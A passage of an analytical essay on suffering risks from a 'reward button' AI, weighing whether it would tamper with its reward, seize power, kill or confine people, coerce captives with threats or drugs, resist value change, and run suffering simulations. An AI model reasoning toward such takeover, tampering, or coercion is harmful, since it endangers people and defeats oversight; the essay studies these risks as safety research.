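Turner disputes the premise that an agent trained with reward will pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose reward over other things, such as reward without pizza over pizza without reward. He strongly disagrees with the many people who expect training to produce one. In a note added in 2023, he limits the claim to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a world-model to plan with. The agents that Byrnes and Cohen discuss do plan with a world-model, so the essay does not settle what they would want.

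Cohen answers that some tasks require an agent to pursue reward deliberately. Suppose an agent keeps facing unfamiliar video games and gets 50 attempts at each. To play well, it has to find out what produces reward in each new game and do it. He argues that an agent that learned to do this in games would find that the same strategy works elsewhere.

Some readers of his essay objected that a player can try hard for a high score without wanting points from cheating, and that a monk can refuse a narcotic because he knows it would change what he cares about. These objections are good if the agent already has firm goals, as a button-seeker might. They are weaker for the kind of agent that Cohen and his co-authors analyse, which still treats reward as its best evidence about what its goal is.

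Readers also questioned how the six assumptions lead to catastrophe, since an agent could tamper with its reward and then leave everyone alone. The argument about energy is meant to answer this objection. It works for an agent that would use any amount of energy to reduce its risk slightly, but an agent that gave little weight to the distant future, or stopped protecting its camera once it was safe enough, might leave people enough energy to survive.

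Cohen himself later noticed a gap in the argument, which requires that the agent can test its two explanations. An agent that knows it will never see another reward cannot test them, so it would be rational for it to pursue both goals at once, weighting each by how likely its explanation seems. In the magic box example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and devote vast resources both to guarding it and to raising the number on the box, which means making the world better.

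Cohen considers this possibility hopeful, but it is less so if we replace the magic box with a reward button. An AI that could not tell whether it wanted the signal or a press by a human hand might secure the signal and also keep some people pressing the button. The second goal, which in Cohen's example was a reason to improve the world, would then be a reason to hold people captive.

### Keeping people or killing them

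An AI that wants a person to press the button would need to keep at least one person alive. But people who aren't pressing it would only be a threat to the AI, so it might kill most people and confine the rest.

An AI that wasn't sure whether it needed people would have to compare two risks. Let h be its estimate of the probability that a robot's presses would not satisfy it, and p its estimate of the probability that human captives would wreck its plan. If V is the value of all the presses it hopes for, replacing everyone with robots has an expected value of (1 − h)V, and keeping people to press the button has an expected value of (1 − p)V. Keeping people is therefore better for the AI whenever h is larger than p, as it would be if h were 5% and p were 1%. The AI could also use robots and store frozen embryos in case it needed people later, which would leave nobody alive to suffer or rebel.

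The simplest way to reduce the doubt is to have a robot press the button. The reward is the same whether a person or a robot presses it, so a few robot presses would teach the AI to value them as it values human ones. Robots don't sleep or revolt, so the AI would probably soon prefer them. Continued learning therefore tends to remove the AI's need for people, which makes it less likely to keep them captive for long.

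However, the AI might refuse to run the test if it wanted to protect its current values, as Byrnes expects. If it valued having humans press the button and foresaw that robot presses would change that value, it might avoid robot presses altogether. It would then need people indefinitely.

### How captives would live

An AI that needed people to press its button would have to make them press it and stop them from damaging it. Threats are the quickest method, and an AI that had just escaped might have no other, since it could threaten someone over the phone long before it could alter a brain. A captive who pressed once a second for 16 hours a day would press the button about 21 million times a year. Exhaustion and injured hands would make such a life miserable even if the AI never tortured anyone.

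Over time, threats have serious disadvantages for the AI. Every frightened captive has a motive to smash the button, so the AI has to watch them constantly. It must also carry out some of its threats, which may injure the people it relies on. It could instead give captives a pleasant drug after each press, much as its developers taught it to want presses, and they might then help to guard the button. If the AI had plenty of resources, it could reward people with comfort and safety while denying them the freedom to interfere.

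Drugs can lose their effect, damage health and cause painful withdrawal. Heavily drugged people may also stop pressing the button. An AI that was very good at medicine could perhaps solve these problems, but it might have to experiment on unwilling people first.

If breeding eager pressers took ten generations of 20 years each, ordinary people would have to press the button for 200 years in the meantime. Direct changes to genes or brains might be faster. In either case, the AI would be selecting people for how much they press, and someone who feels terrible whenever they stop may press as often as someone who enjoys it. The AI would have no reason to prefer one over the other unless their feelings affected how much they pressed. Byrnes similarly wonders whether developers could make the AI itself feel drawn to the button without much unpleasant anxiety when no press comes, but he doesn't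 know.

A capable AI would therefore usually have more reason to make its captives willing to press the button than to keep hurting them. This supports Byrnes's view that the s-risk is low, although willing captives could still suffer badly if they pressed it compulsively.

It also assumes that the AI would be satisfied with presses from drugged or altered people. Byrnes's uncertainty about how learned wants generalise matters most for this assumption. In training, the AI saw healthy, free adults press the button after it had done what they asked. It might come to value every press, or only presses by people who resemble its developers, or only presses by people who understand what they are doing. In a reply to a reader, Byrnes says it might want the button pressed "in some ways but not others".

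If the AI placed little value on presses by drugged people, it would have to rely on payment or threats. If it wanted its original developers to press, it might keep those few people alive for as long as medicine allowed, whatever condition they were in. If it valued only presses that people made freely, it would have a reason not to threaten anyone.

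## Could it keep enough people captive for the suffering to be astronomical?

In the comments on *Reward button alignment*, Skade pictured 10⁴⁰ people forced to press buttons. That would be an s-risk on almost any definition, but it requires five things to be true of the same AI:

1. Its goal requires people to do the pressing.
2. More presses are always better, however many it already has.
3. Nothing cheaper than a person, and nothing without feelings, counts as a person.
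4. The pressing hurts.
5. It controls resources far beyond Earth.

If any of these conditions is false, the suffering is usually no more than one planet's population could undergo. We can't estimate the risk by multiplying five probabilities, though, because the conditions affect one another. An AI that always wants more presses has a strong reason to leave Earth and gather resources. But an AI skilled enough to settle other stars could probably also make pressing pleasant, so an AI that can hold more captives is also less likely to make them suffer.

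### How many people could there be?

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could hold 10²³ biological people. This assumes that it has 10¹³ stars and that ten billion people could live around an average star. Bostrom used the estimate to show how many good lives we lose by delaying the settlement of space, but the same arithmetic works for captives.

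Simulated people would take up far less room. Bostrom cites an estimate that computers built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and puts the human brain at about 10¹⁷ or less. Then

10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per mind = 10³⁸ minds at once.

If each simulated person lives for a century, the total is Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ lives a century, or 10⁴⁰ person-years. Byrnes's example of an s-risk therefore roughly equals what the supercluster could produce in one century if every star's full capacity were used to simulate people. Skade's 10⁴⁰ people would take either a hundred centuries or a larger number of stars. Bostrom notes that the supercluster is only a small part of what a civilisation could colonise.

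Whether biological people could reach 10⁴⁰ person-years depends on how many each star can support. On Bostrom's deliberately cautious estimate of ten billion per star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people. They would need 10¹⁷ years, about ten thousand times as long as the longest-lived stars burn, so reaching that total would require simulated people. But stars may be able to support far more than ten billion people each. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If each person needed 10,000 watts of sunlight for food and shelter, habitats that caught all of it could support 4 × 10²² people. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but even 1% of that number around each star would bring the supercluster to 10⁴⁰ person-years in about 2.5 million years.

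A number far smaller than 10⁴⁰ would be enough for an s-risk. If 10²³ people suffered for one century, the total would be 10²⁵ person-years, almost three trillion times all the years that humans have lived so far. Even 350 stars with ten billion captives each would produce a thousand times the human total in a thousand years. The supercluster is more than 100 million light-years across, so an AI would need tens of millions of years to occupy it, but it could cause an s-risk long before then. Physical limits wouldn't prevent this, so any limit would have to come from the AI's goals.

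### What more pressers are worth

The table compares three goals an AI might have. In each case, the AI can keep one presser or fill the supercluster with them.

| Goal | Value of one reliable presser | Value of 10²³ pressers | Best use of spare resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped reward: at most 1 per step, with γ = 0.99 | 100 | 100 | Protecting the button |
| As many presses as possible, with no limit | 1 press per second | 10²³ presses per second | More pressers |
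| Bostrom's tokens, counting one token per presser | 0.99 | Almost exactly 1 | Protecting the tokens |

A capped reward is the simplest to analyse. Suppose the reward system can deliver at most r in each time step. One standard measure of an agent's success, which *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) sets out, is the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor below 1. Even if the agent gets the largest possible reward in every step forever, the total is only

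r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ).

With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 100. One person who reliably presses one button gives the AI all 100, and a second person adds nothing while the first keeps pressing. Some researchers instead measure average reward per step, which can't exceed r, so one secure button is again enough.

The AI can still gain by making the button more secure. If the arrangement has probability s of surviving each step, the expected total is r / (1 − γs), which is about 91 at s = 0.999 and about 99 at s = 0.9999. Cohen and Hutter's camera agent also has a capped reward, and they expect its spare energy to go into a "fortress" around the camera (*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, The Conversation). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI able to tamper with its reward would seek enough power to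 give itself the maximum "until the end of time". Neither argument includes a reason for the AI to want more people.

If it did need people, it would probably want some in reserve. Suppose it set up several separate stations, each with an independent 1% chance of failing. The chance of all of them failing would be one in a million with three stations and 10⁻⁴⁰ with twenty. After the first few, dangers that threatened every station at once, such as a rival AI, would matter much more than the number of stations. Each new group of captives might also sabotage the button. An AI like this might keep thousands or millions of people, but it would have little reason to fill a galaxy with them.

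Even an AI that held only a thousand pressers at a time could reach a total of 10¹³ person-years by replacing those who died for ten billion years. That is about three times the human total so far. Only an AI that cares about the very distant future would do this. The total would reach the trillions of person-years that Byrnes thought might still qualify as an s-risk, but it is far below 10⁴⁰.

### Does the cap limit what the AI wants?

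A cap on reward limits what the reward function can deliver, but the AI chooses plans with its value function, which might overestimate a situation it has never met. Suppose it expects ten people pressing at once to be worth 10, but the capped system delivers only 1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no later rewards to consider, its estimate falls to 5.5 after the first trial, 3.25 after the second and 2.125 after the third, so the AI soon learns that the extra pressers add no reward.

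But an AI that controlled its own hardware could wire each new button to add its own reward. Ten presses would then bring a reward of 10, and learning would strengthen the AI's desire for more buttons instead of removing it. The cap is therefore reliable only while the AI can't change the reward system or doesn't want to.

The AI might also, from the start, want as many presses as possible, which is the goal Skade's picture depends on. During training, two presses bring twice as much reward as one, and the developers never show it a billion people pressing together. A desire for more presses without limit therefore fits that experience just as well as a desire for one steady presser. For an AI with this unlimited desire, ten billion pressers are ten billion times as good as one. If it had a million pressers, it would risk them all for a 1% chance of getting a billion, because the gamble would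 yield ten million pressers on average.

### How far ahead it looks

Even an unlimited desire for presses might not make distant stars worth settling. Suppose the AI gives a press t years from now a weight of e^(−λt), where λ sets how quickly it loses interest in later presses. If it spreads in all directions at nearly the speed of light, the number of stars it has reached grows roughly with t³. The presses at time t are then worth something proportional to

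t³ × e^(−λt),

which is largest at t = 3/λ and then falls towards zero.

*We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* suggests giving an AI a harmless goal, such as how long a tungsten cube stays on a particular desk, and having it discount the future steeply. The paper's discount of 21% a year puts half the total value in the first three years, which makes λ about 0.23. If an AI discounted button presses at that rate, the value of its empire would peak after 13 years. It could have reached only a few dozen stars by then, and it would place little value on the rest. If it discounted by one part in a million a year, the peak would come after three million years, when it could have occupied our whole galaxy.

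Developers have some freedom to choose how far ahead the AI cares about button presses. The owner in Byrnes's example waits a year before he presses the button, so the AI must care about presses at least a few years away, but it doesn't have to care about presses a million years away. However, a learned value function may not follow the discount rate its designers chose, especially for plans unlike any in training.

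A steep discount also helps much less if simulated people count. On Bostrom's figures, computers around the Sun alone could run 10²⁵ minds at once. If the computers took 30 years to build, the cube's discount rate would reduce the value of the minds' button presses by a factor of about a thousand, but those presses would still be worth over a trillion times as much as presses by everyone now alive. In about ten microseconds, the minds would together live as many years as all of humanity has so far. An AI could do this without leaving the solar system, though it would have to leave Earth.

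### Goals with diminishing returns

Under Bostrom's scheme, where secret strings of numbers serve as reward tokens, the AI's utility after n tokens is

U(n) = 1 − 0.01ⁿ.

After ten tokens, only 10⁻²⁰ of the possible utility is left, so another 10²³ tokens would add almost nothing. The operators also generate the strings before they build the AI, so captives couldn't make more of them. In the same passage, Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is that one particular red button, which doesn't have to do anything, is never pressed. This goal also gives the AI nothing to accumulate, and a person near the button would only be a risk, because they might press it.

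The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill have recently proposed something similar for money, computing power and other resources. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, recommend training AIs towards the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. With α = 0.01 per dollar, the AI prefers a certain $40, which scores 0.330, to an even chance of $100 or nothing, which scores 0.316.

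They want to make rebellion a poor bet. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it wants resources without limit, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. With the function above, about $394 is enough, even if the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay. Spread out over time, that is roughly ten cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI almost certain of victory would still rebel, because no promise of payment could be as reliable as its own success.

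The same function would also weaken the AI's motive to expand after a takeover. With $10,000, it would already have all but about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the utility it could ever get from wealth, so a second planet or galaxy would add almost nothing.

Even a tiny gain may be enough for an AI that has no other use for its resources. If extra pressers had no downside, it would take them for a gain of 10⁻²⁰. But real captives bring risks. If another group of pressers would add 10⁻²⁰ to the AI's expected utility and a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of losing everything, the AI does better without them. It reaches that point after a few groups when returns diminish this quickly, but may never reach it when every press is worth as much as the last.

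The scheme has a more serious weakness if the AI wants anything else. Thornley and MacAskill considered compensating AIs with "points", a score that people control, which is much like giving them button presses. They advise against it because an AI might value each extra point less and also want something else without limit. Suppose 99.9% of a button-seeker's motivation comes from a capped desire for presses, and 0.1% from a desire for as many human pressers as possible. Once it has secured all the presses it wants, it puts nearly all its spare resources into getting more pressers.

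Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers who still control an AI give it whatever it wants that they can easily provide, such as a high score, so that it has less to gain by rebelling. But if 90% of the AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious, satisfying the easy part leaves an AI that acts almost entirely on its ambitions. As long as developers could take back what they had given it, the fear of getting caught would restrain it, but an AI that had already taken over would not have that fear.

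A cap therefore has to cover everything the AI wants. In Byrnes's procedure, the developers switch off other drives before they introduce the button, which should help. But Skade asked whether the AI might come to value things that had merely helped it predict presses. If the number of available pressers were one of those things, a cap on reward would not cover it.

### Can training produce diminishing returns?

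The evidence so far comes from language models that answer questions about money. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as though they were always given such a description. They then offered the models choices between gambles. In one, the safer option had an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000. The riskier option had a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of the same loss. The function with α = 0.01 favours the safer option, although the riskier one pays far more on average.

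When the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best-trained versions of the two Qwen models still chose as intended 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. But the larger of the two Gemma models was too cautious on every question that tested the exact degree of risk aversion, and all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate reward. That preference might be useful in a button-seeker, since an AI that cared only about early presses would have less reason to settle distant stars.

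Dhoot and colleagues also report that in earlier experiments by Zhang and others, risk aversion learned at low stakes only partly carried over to astronomical stakes. A choice involving control of a supercluster is about as far from the training data as a choice could be, so this partial success is only weakly reassuring.

Nor does a bounded reward stop an AI from tampering. In the experiments of *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), the reward works like relief from hunger. If d is the size of the agent's need, each step pays the drop in d, and the payments over an episode add up to

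(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_(T−1) − d_T) = d₀ − d_T.

The agent can never collect more relief than the need it started with. Across several tasks, agents still learned to use an action that reset their needs directly, without doing the work. This matters more for control than for the number of captives, because an agent that can satisfy itself by tampering doesn't need people to press the button. Cohen and colleagues list risk aversion as a possible remedy for reward tampering, but they have concerns about it and about the other remedies they discuss.

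### Would simulated pressers have to feel anything?

An AI that accepts simulated pressers doesn't require them to have human bodies, and it probably doesn't require a physical button. It might not require the pressers to have minds either.

The substitute that needs the least computing power is an animation of someone pressing a button. If this takes a millionth of the computing power of a simulated brain, an AI that wants as many presses as possible would get a million times as many by using animations, and nobody would suffer. Its training might well have prepared it to accept them, because Byrnes's developers show it the presses on a video feed, so it sees a moving picture of a person just before each reward.

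*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that this kind of replacement is the normal result of optimisation. In its example, an AI that values the kind of truths people tend to express would still have better ways to get more of them than keeping people around to talk. The argument is strong when people are only a means of producing something else, but weaker when the goal itself specifies a person, because a substitute then has to count as one. Even then, an AI would have a reason to prefer whichever beings meet its definition and need the fewest resources, and these may be very unlike us.

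A capable AI would know the difference between a person and a film of a person, and might care about it. If it insisted on a complete working simulation of a human brain, the simulation might suffer, though philosophers dispute whether simulated brains can feel at all. There would therefore be 10³⁸ suffering pressers only if the AI rejected animations and simple programs but accepted a person with no body. Byrnes's training procedure isn't designed to produce that combination, but it doesn't rule it out.

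An AI that accepted button presses only from biological humans would avoid this difficulty. It could still hold up to 10²³ captives on Bostrom's cautious figures, which makes it the simpler route to an s-risk. It would have to want human presses without limit, be patient enough to settle other stars, and never accept robots in place of people.

Simulation would also change what pressing was like. An AI that counted presses would not need to simulate the hours between them. It could save a rested simulated person's state a second before a press and run that second repeatedly, so the person's hands would never get tired and they would never remember the previous press. Whether this added up to astronomical suffering would depend on how the person felt during that second.

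## Could it cause suffering on a vast scale as a by-product?

An AI could cause astronomical suffering without holding anyone captive if it ran computations that contained feeling minds because the results were useful to it. If it placed no value on avoiding suffering, it would have no reason to stop. This would be an incidental s-risk. It could happen even if the AI's goal didn't involve people or endless button presses, as long as the AI had a great deal of computing power and some use for such minds.

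When people cause suffering for convenience, other people often object. Kaj Sotala, interviewed in the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), gives the example of factory farming, which many people work hard to reform. If an AI without empathy controlled the world, nobody would be able to make such reforms.

### Simulated people and simulated evolution

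In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI that simulates people in enough detail to make them conscious. It could put them in various situations to study human psychology and society, then delete them. He calls such harm "mind crime". Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might simulate the history of life on Earth to judge whether to expect other intelligent civilisations. If the simulation included animals' brains in full, it might also reproduce their hunger, disease and fear.

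The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide predicts that advanced civilisations will want faithful simulations because they make better forecasts. Whoever ran them might leave suffering in a simulation because removing it would make the results less accurate or take effort.

Replaying evolution once in simulation could cause enough suffering to be an s-risk. On the earlier estimate, wild vertebrates have lived about 5 × 10²⁰ animal-years, far more than people have. Suppose each animal took 10¹⁷ operations per second to simulate, as much as a human brain and far more than a fish would need. The replay would then take about 1.6 × 10⁴⁵ operations. Computers around a single star, at Bostrom's figure of 10⁴² operations per second, could do that in 26 minutes. A real replay would take longer because each generation has to wait for the one before it, and simulating the animals' surroundings would also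 take computing power. Even so, an AI that controlled one star could run a great many replays.

But the AI might not need that much detail. An insurer can predict how many drivers will crash without simulating their brains. Similarly, to estimate how often intelligence evolves, the AI might need to know only how quickly populations grow and how often useful mutations appear. It would have to simulate brains only for questions it couldn't answer well with a simpler model, such as whether a species with a certain kind of mind would go on to build spacecraft. Nobody knows how many questions are like that, or whether the simulations needed to answer them would feel anything.

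### What a button-seeker would want to find out

After taking power, a button-seeker would still try to learn what could stop the button from being pressed. Many of the dangers, such as asteroids and worn-out wiring, involve no minds. Others come from agents that the AI must predict, including rival AIs, human rebels and perhaps alien civilisations.

An AI that relied on human pressers would also have reason to predict when they might refuse, fall ill or attack the button. Suppose it held a million captives and tested its plans on 1,000 simulated versions of each, running continuously. Over 3,500 years, the billion simulated people would live a total of 3.5 trillion years, about the combined length of all human lives so far. They would also be safer for the AI to hold than the captives, since they couldn't reach the button.

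That much simulation would probably be wasteful. The AI would have years of records of what its captives did, and it would mostly need to know whether they were about to cause trouble. If robots could press the button, the AI would have no lasting need to predict human pressers.

A cap on reward affects this risk differently from the risk of mass captivity. Suppose an AI thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that an unknown civilisation will destroy its button, and that detailed simulations of alien life would halve that chance. Running them would take 1% of its computing power. If the AI wanted as many simulated pressers as possible, it would lose 1% of its presses to gain half a billionth of their total value. The loss would be 20 million times the gain, so it wouldn't run the simulations. But if one secure button already gave the AI all the reward it could get, it would have no other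 use for that computing power, so it would run the simulations even for such a small gain.

The cap removes the AI's motive to fill galaxies with captives, which leaves it more computing power for research and defence. This research would have limits, because further simulations would add nothing once the AI had answered a question well enough, and an AI that discounted the future steeply wouldn't care about aliens who might arrive in a million years.

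### Digital workers

The AI would also need to maintain power plants, build computers and guard the button. It might delegate this work to robots or software. Sotala and Gloor argue that some of these workers might feel pain. Pain guides animals' behaviour in useful ways, and its evolution suggests that it might be the simplest way to do this. An AI indifferent to suffering would build pain into its workers if that made them more effective.

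Such workers might also feel little pleasure to balance the pain. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's idea that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as fleeing, while positive ones encourage play and help an individual build skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers might find the specific reactions useful but have little reason to want workers who built up resources of their own.

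The number of workers could easily be astronomical. Computers around the Sun could run 10²⁵ minds. If one trillionth of these were suffering workers, there would be 10¹³ of them, and in one year they would live almost three times as many years as all humans so far have lived in total.

However, evolution is a poor guide to what an engineer would choose. Animals evolved to find damage unpleasant and learn to avoid it because evolution can't write instructions directly into their brains, but an AI could do that for its workers. Sotala and Gloor report a related argument by West, who holds that people who permit cruelty are generally "not evil, just lazy". Machines reduced the demand for slaves, and meat grown from cells might one day reduce the demand for factory farming. An indifferent AI would use whichever workers needed fewer resources, even if the difference were slight and those workers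 suffered. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, it's unclear how hard it would be to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all.

Pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people still recognise pain but aren't bothered by it, offers some hope. Sotala takes it as a sign that pain can be separated from suffering. He sees pain as a signal that draws attention, and suffering as not wanting to be aware of that signal. He contrasts his view with that of Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, who thinks any negative feedback may involve some suffering. Sotala admits that he has no rigorous argument for being more optimistic. The condition shows that pain and suffering can be separated in a human brain, but it doesn't show that workers without suffering would be as good at avoiding damage.

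### Very small minds

Tomasik considers even simpler candidates in Reducing Suffering's *What are suffering subroutines?*. A subroutine is a piece of a program that does one job, but he uses the word for any part of a larger system that seems to pursue a goal. An operating system may shut down a process before it finishes. In a brain, one group of neurons may trigger fear of a hose that looks like a snake, and another group that recognises the hose may override it. He asks whether the overridden group suffers very slightly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) suggests that we may consider even automated stock trading at least somewhat conscious.

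If such parts can suffer, we can infer little about their welfare from the welfare of the whole system. Tomasik uses a thought experiment in which the citizens of China imitate a brain by passing messages over telephones. The brain might be happy and relaxed while the citizens are exhausted and miserable. By the same reasoning, a button-seeker that had everything it wanted might still contain an enormous amount of suffering.

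To assess a physical process P, Tomasik proposes considering each concept C that might describe it:

value(P) = Σ value(C) × plausibility(P, C).

He suggests −100 as a possible value for seriously frustrating an agent's goals. If a small program fits the description "an agent whose goals are frustrated" with a plausibility of one in a billion, its frustration has a value of −10⁻⁷. If the AI ran 10³⁰ of these programs, their total would be −10²³, which is as bad as frustrating 10²¹ full agents. If the plausibility were 10⁻³⁰ instead, all the programs together would count as one agent. We can't determine the right plausibility by experiment, so we can't use this calculation to decide whether small subprocesses are an s-risk or a trivial concern.

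Tomasik is undecided. He says that he isn't strongly moved by present-day software, and he points out that if we count every system that seems to pursue something, we would have to worry far more about physics than about AI. Two electrons repel each other, so we could say that they "prefer" to be apart, and there are vastly more particles than programs.

### Would a paperclip-maker be any safer?

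These risks come from indifference, which is common to many goals. The standard example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Like a button-seeker, it would need to understand its rivals, but it would need far more workers than an AI that only guarded a button. The table compares it with three button-seekers, assuming all of them look far ahead.

| Goal | Lasting reason to model people | Reason for a large workforce | Other uses for spare computing power |
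|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | Only if people remain a threat | Building factories everywhere | Its energy and materials could make more paperclips |
| One button, pressed by a robot | Only if people remain a threat | Defence | Few |
| One button, pressed by a person | Predicting the presser | Defence | Few |
| As many human presses as possible | Predicting the pressers | Housing and controlling them | More pressers, if simulated ones count |

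A button-seeker could cause more suffering than a paperclip-maker in some ways and less in others. A button-seeker with a capped reward would have more spare computing power for simulations. A paperclip-maker would spread further and employ more workers, but each computer it built would use materials that could have become paperclips. Only an AI that wants humans to press its button would have a special reason to keep simulating human minds, and prediction methods that need less computing power might replace those simulations.

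Byrnes doesn't mention by-products when he judges the s-risk to be very low. Someone who expects powerful AIs to run many suffering simulations should therefore rate the s-risk of a reward button higher than he does. But they should raise their estimate for a paperclip-maker by roughly the same amount, so by-products are a weak reason to single out the reward button.

An AI that cares about people might not be safer in this respect. In his essay on subroutines, Tomasik suggests that a happy civilisation of simulated people could contain more suffering subprocesses than galaxies full of paperclip factories, because human brains have more sophisticated parts than a factory does. But he adds that a paperclip-maker might produce as much suffering by simulating evolution. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2014) leaves open whether AI under human control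 would lead to more suffering than AI that escaped it.

### Could the AI itself suffer?

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have "a pretty clear claim to consciousness". Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, goes much further and argues that even the simple reinforcement-learning programs of the time mattered very slightly. His argument has three premises:

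1. Sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many of the relevant mental operations a system performs and how complex they are.
2. Reinforcement-learning programs perform simplified versions of operations found in animal brains.
3. These operations are relevant to how well an agent's life goes.

The second premise has the best evidence. According to the neuroscience Tomasik cites, short bursts of dopamine in the brain closely match δ, the prediction error in temporal-difference learning.

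The first premise is more controversial. Tomasik argues that brains vary gradually across the animal kingdom, and that a sharp threshold for consciousness would mean that wholly unconscious parents once had a fully conscious child. Many people think that consciousness requires something that simple programs entirely lack, such as a biological brain. Another objection is that parts of our brains are at least as complex as these programs, yet we don't experience them as conscious. Tomasik replies that those parts may themselves be conscious without our being able to tell.

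He compares this to midazolam, a sedative that doctors use during endoscopies. Some patients moan or scream during the procedure but remember nothing afterwards. The example shows that people can suffer without being able to report it later, but it's weak evidence about suffering in parts of a brain, since the whole patient is awake. It is more relevant to simulated people, who might suffer during an experiment even if an AI wiped their memories afterwards.

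Even if an agent can suffer, its reward numbers don't tell us when it does. Suppose an AI must run for exactly five steps and gets 1 for each press and 0 otherwise. Careful work brings two presses, careless work one, and idling none, so the totals are 2, 1 and 0. Now suppose its developers subtract 3 from every reward. A press now scores −2, a step without a press scores −3, and the totals become −13, −14 and −15. Careful work is still the best plan by the same margin, although every number the AI receives is negative. In general, if c is the constant added to each reward and the AI runs for T steps,

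Σ γᵗ(rₜ + c) = Σ γᵗrₜ + c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹).

The last term is the same for every plan, so it can't change which plan is best. An AI that behaves exactly the same after the change is no more obviously in pain than it was before.

This depends on the number of steps being fixed. If the AI could switch itself off after the first step and score 0 from then on, its total would be −3, far better than the −13 it would get for careful work. The sign of the reward would then affect whether the AI has an incentive to keep running.

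Tomasik suggests a similar test for agents that can think about their own experiences: asking whether they would rather have no experience for a while. This test might not work on a button-seeker, because one that expected the same number of presses either way would have no reason to prefer feeling nothing, however bad it felt.

Prediction error (δ) is a more informative measure than the reward itself because subtracting any constant from every reward leaves it unchanged once the AI has learned its new values. Suppose the AI expects a press worth 1 on the final step and doesn't get it, so δ = 0 − 1 = −1. If the developers subtract 3 from every reward, the AI learns to expect −2 and gets −3 when the press doesn't come, so δ is still −1.

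Prediction error can't be the whole of happiness. An AI that received every button press exactly as expected would have a prediction error of zero, but Tomasik points out that we enjoy a reward mainly when we consume it, not when it surprises us. He also distinguishes wanting from liking. Some addicts crave a drug intensely without enjoying it, which the economist Robin Hanson has described as hell.

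### Addiction before and after a takeover

Byrnes worries that his design resembles getting a person addicted to a drug and then offering it only in return for obedience. He calls this "probably a mean and bad way to treat AGIs", but is less sure on reflection because the AI might not find the waiting unpleasant. Removing the AI's other drives could make the waiting worse. In a reply to a reader, Byrnes compares the result to clinical depression, in which music, friends and curiosity lose their appeal. If an AI that had earned its owner $1 billion could suffer, it might spend the year before its button was pressed wanting only that press and enjoying nothing else.

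He finds some comfort in the fact that the arrangement can't last, writing that "if it's a moral tragedy, at least it will be a short-lived one." This is a good answer to concerns about the developers' treatment of the AI, because they will eventually shut it down, change the design or lose control. If the AI controlled its own button, it would no longer have to wait for anyone.

But the AI may still be able to suffer after this arrangement ends. It might send copies of itself to guard distant power plants or watch for rivals, and those copies would never receive reward from a button press. If they kept learning, their desire for presses could fade. With a learning rate of 0.5, a copy that watched ten presses without receiving any reward would then value a press at less than a thousandth of the original amount. The AI would have a reason to prevent this, since a copy that no longer cared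 about the button might stop guarding it. It could give each copy its own source of reward, or stop the copies from learning and leave them wanting a press indefinitely.

A billion such copies running for a million years would live a total of 10¹⁵ years, almost 300 times as many as all people so far have lived. If their craving felt like an addict's, the tragedy would be large and long-lasting. An AI with time to design better guards would probably choose simpler programs that used less computing power and had no craving to manage. But copying itself would be easiest just after its escape, when it had the least time to design anything else.

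## How does the danger compare with threats and errors that invert a goal?

Utility inversion could be far worse than indifference. An AI that pursued the outcomes that human values rank lowest would keep looking for ways to make suffering more intense and widespread, which a button-seeker has no reason to do for its own sake. Skade suspected that most expected suffering would come from inversion.

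An extortionist could cause suffering by threatening to do whatever its target most hates, then carrying out the threat when the target refuses to give in. A programming error could reverse a plus or minus sign, so that an AI pursues what its developers wanted it to avoid. Developers could also produce a near miss, an AI with almost the right values but a flaw that makes it cause suffering.

Some agents might want suffering directly, out of sadism or revenge. The guide from the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AIs could become vengeful through selection pressures like those that made humans vengeful. In Byrnes's procedure, the AI learns about its button in a closed laboratory with no competitors. It faces no such pressure there, so there is little reason to expect either motive.

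### Sign errors

Researchers at OpenAI describe a real sign error in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training language models to continue a piece of text in ways that people would rate highly. A reward model learned to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to score well. To keep the text readable, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from natural language. The score was

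r − βK,

where r is the predicted rating, K measures the drift, and β sets the size of the penalty.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the net effect was to train the model on

−r − βK.

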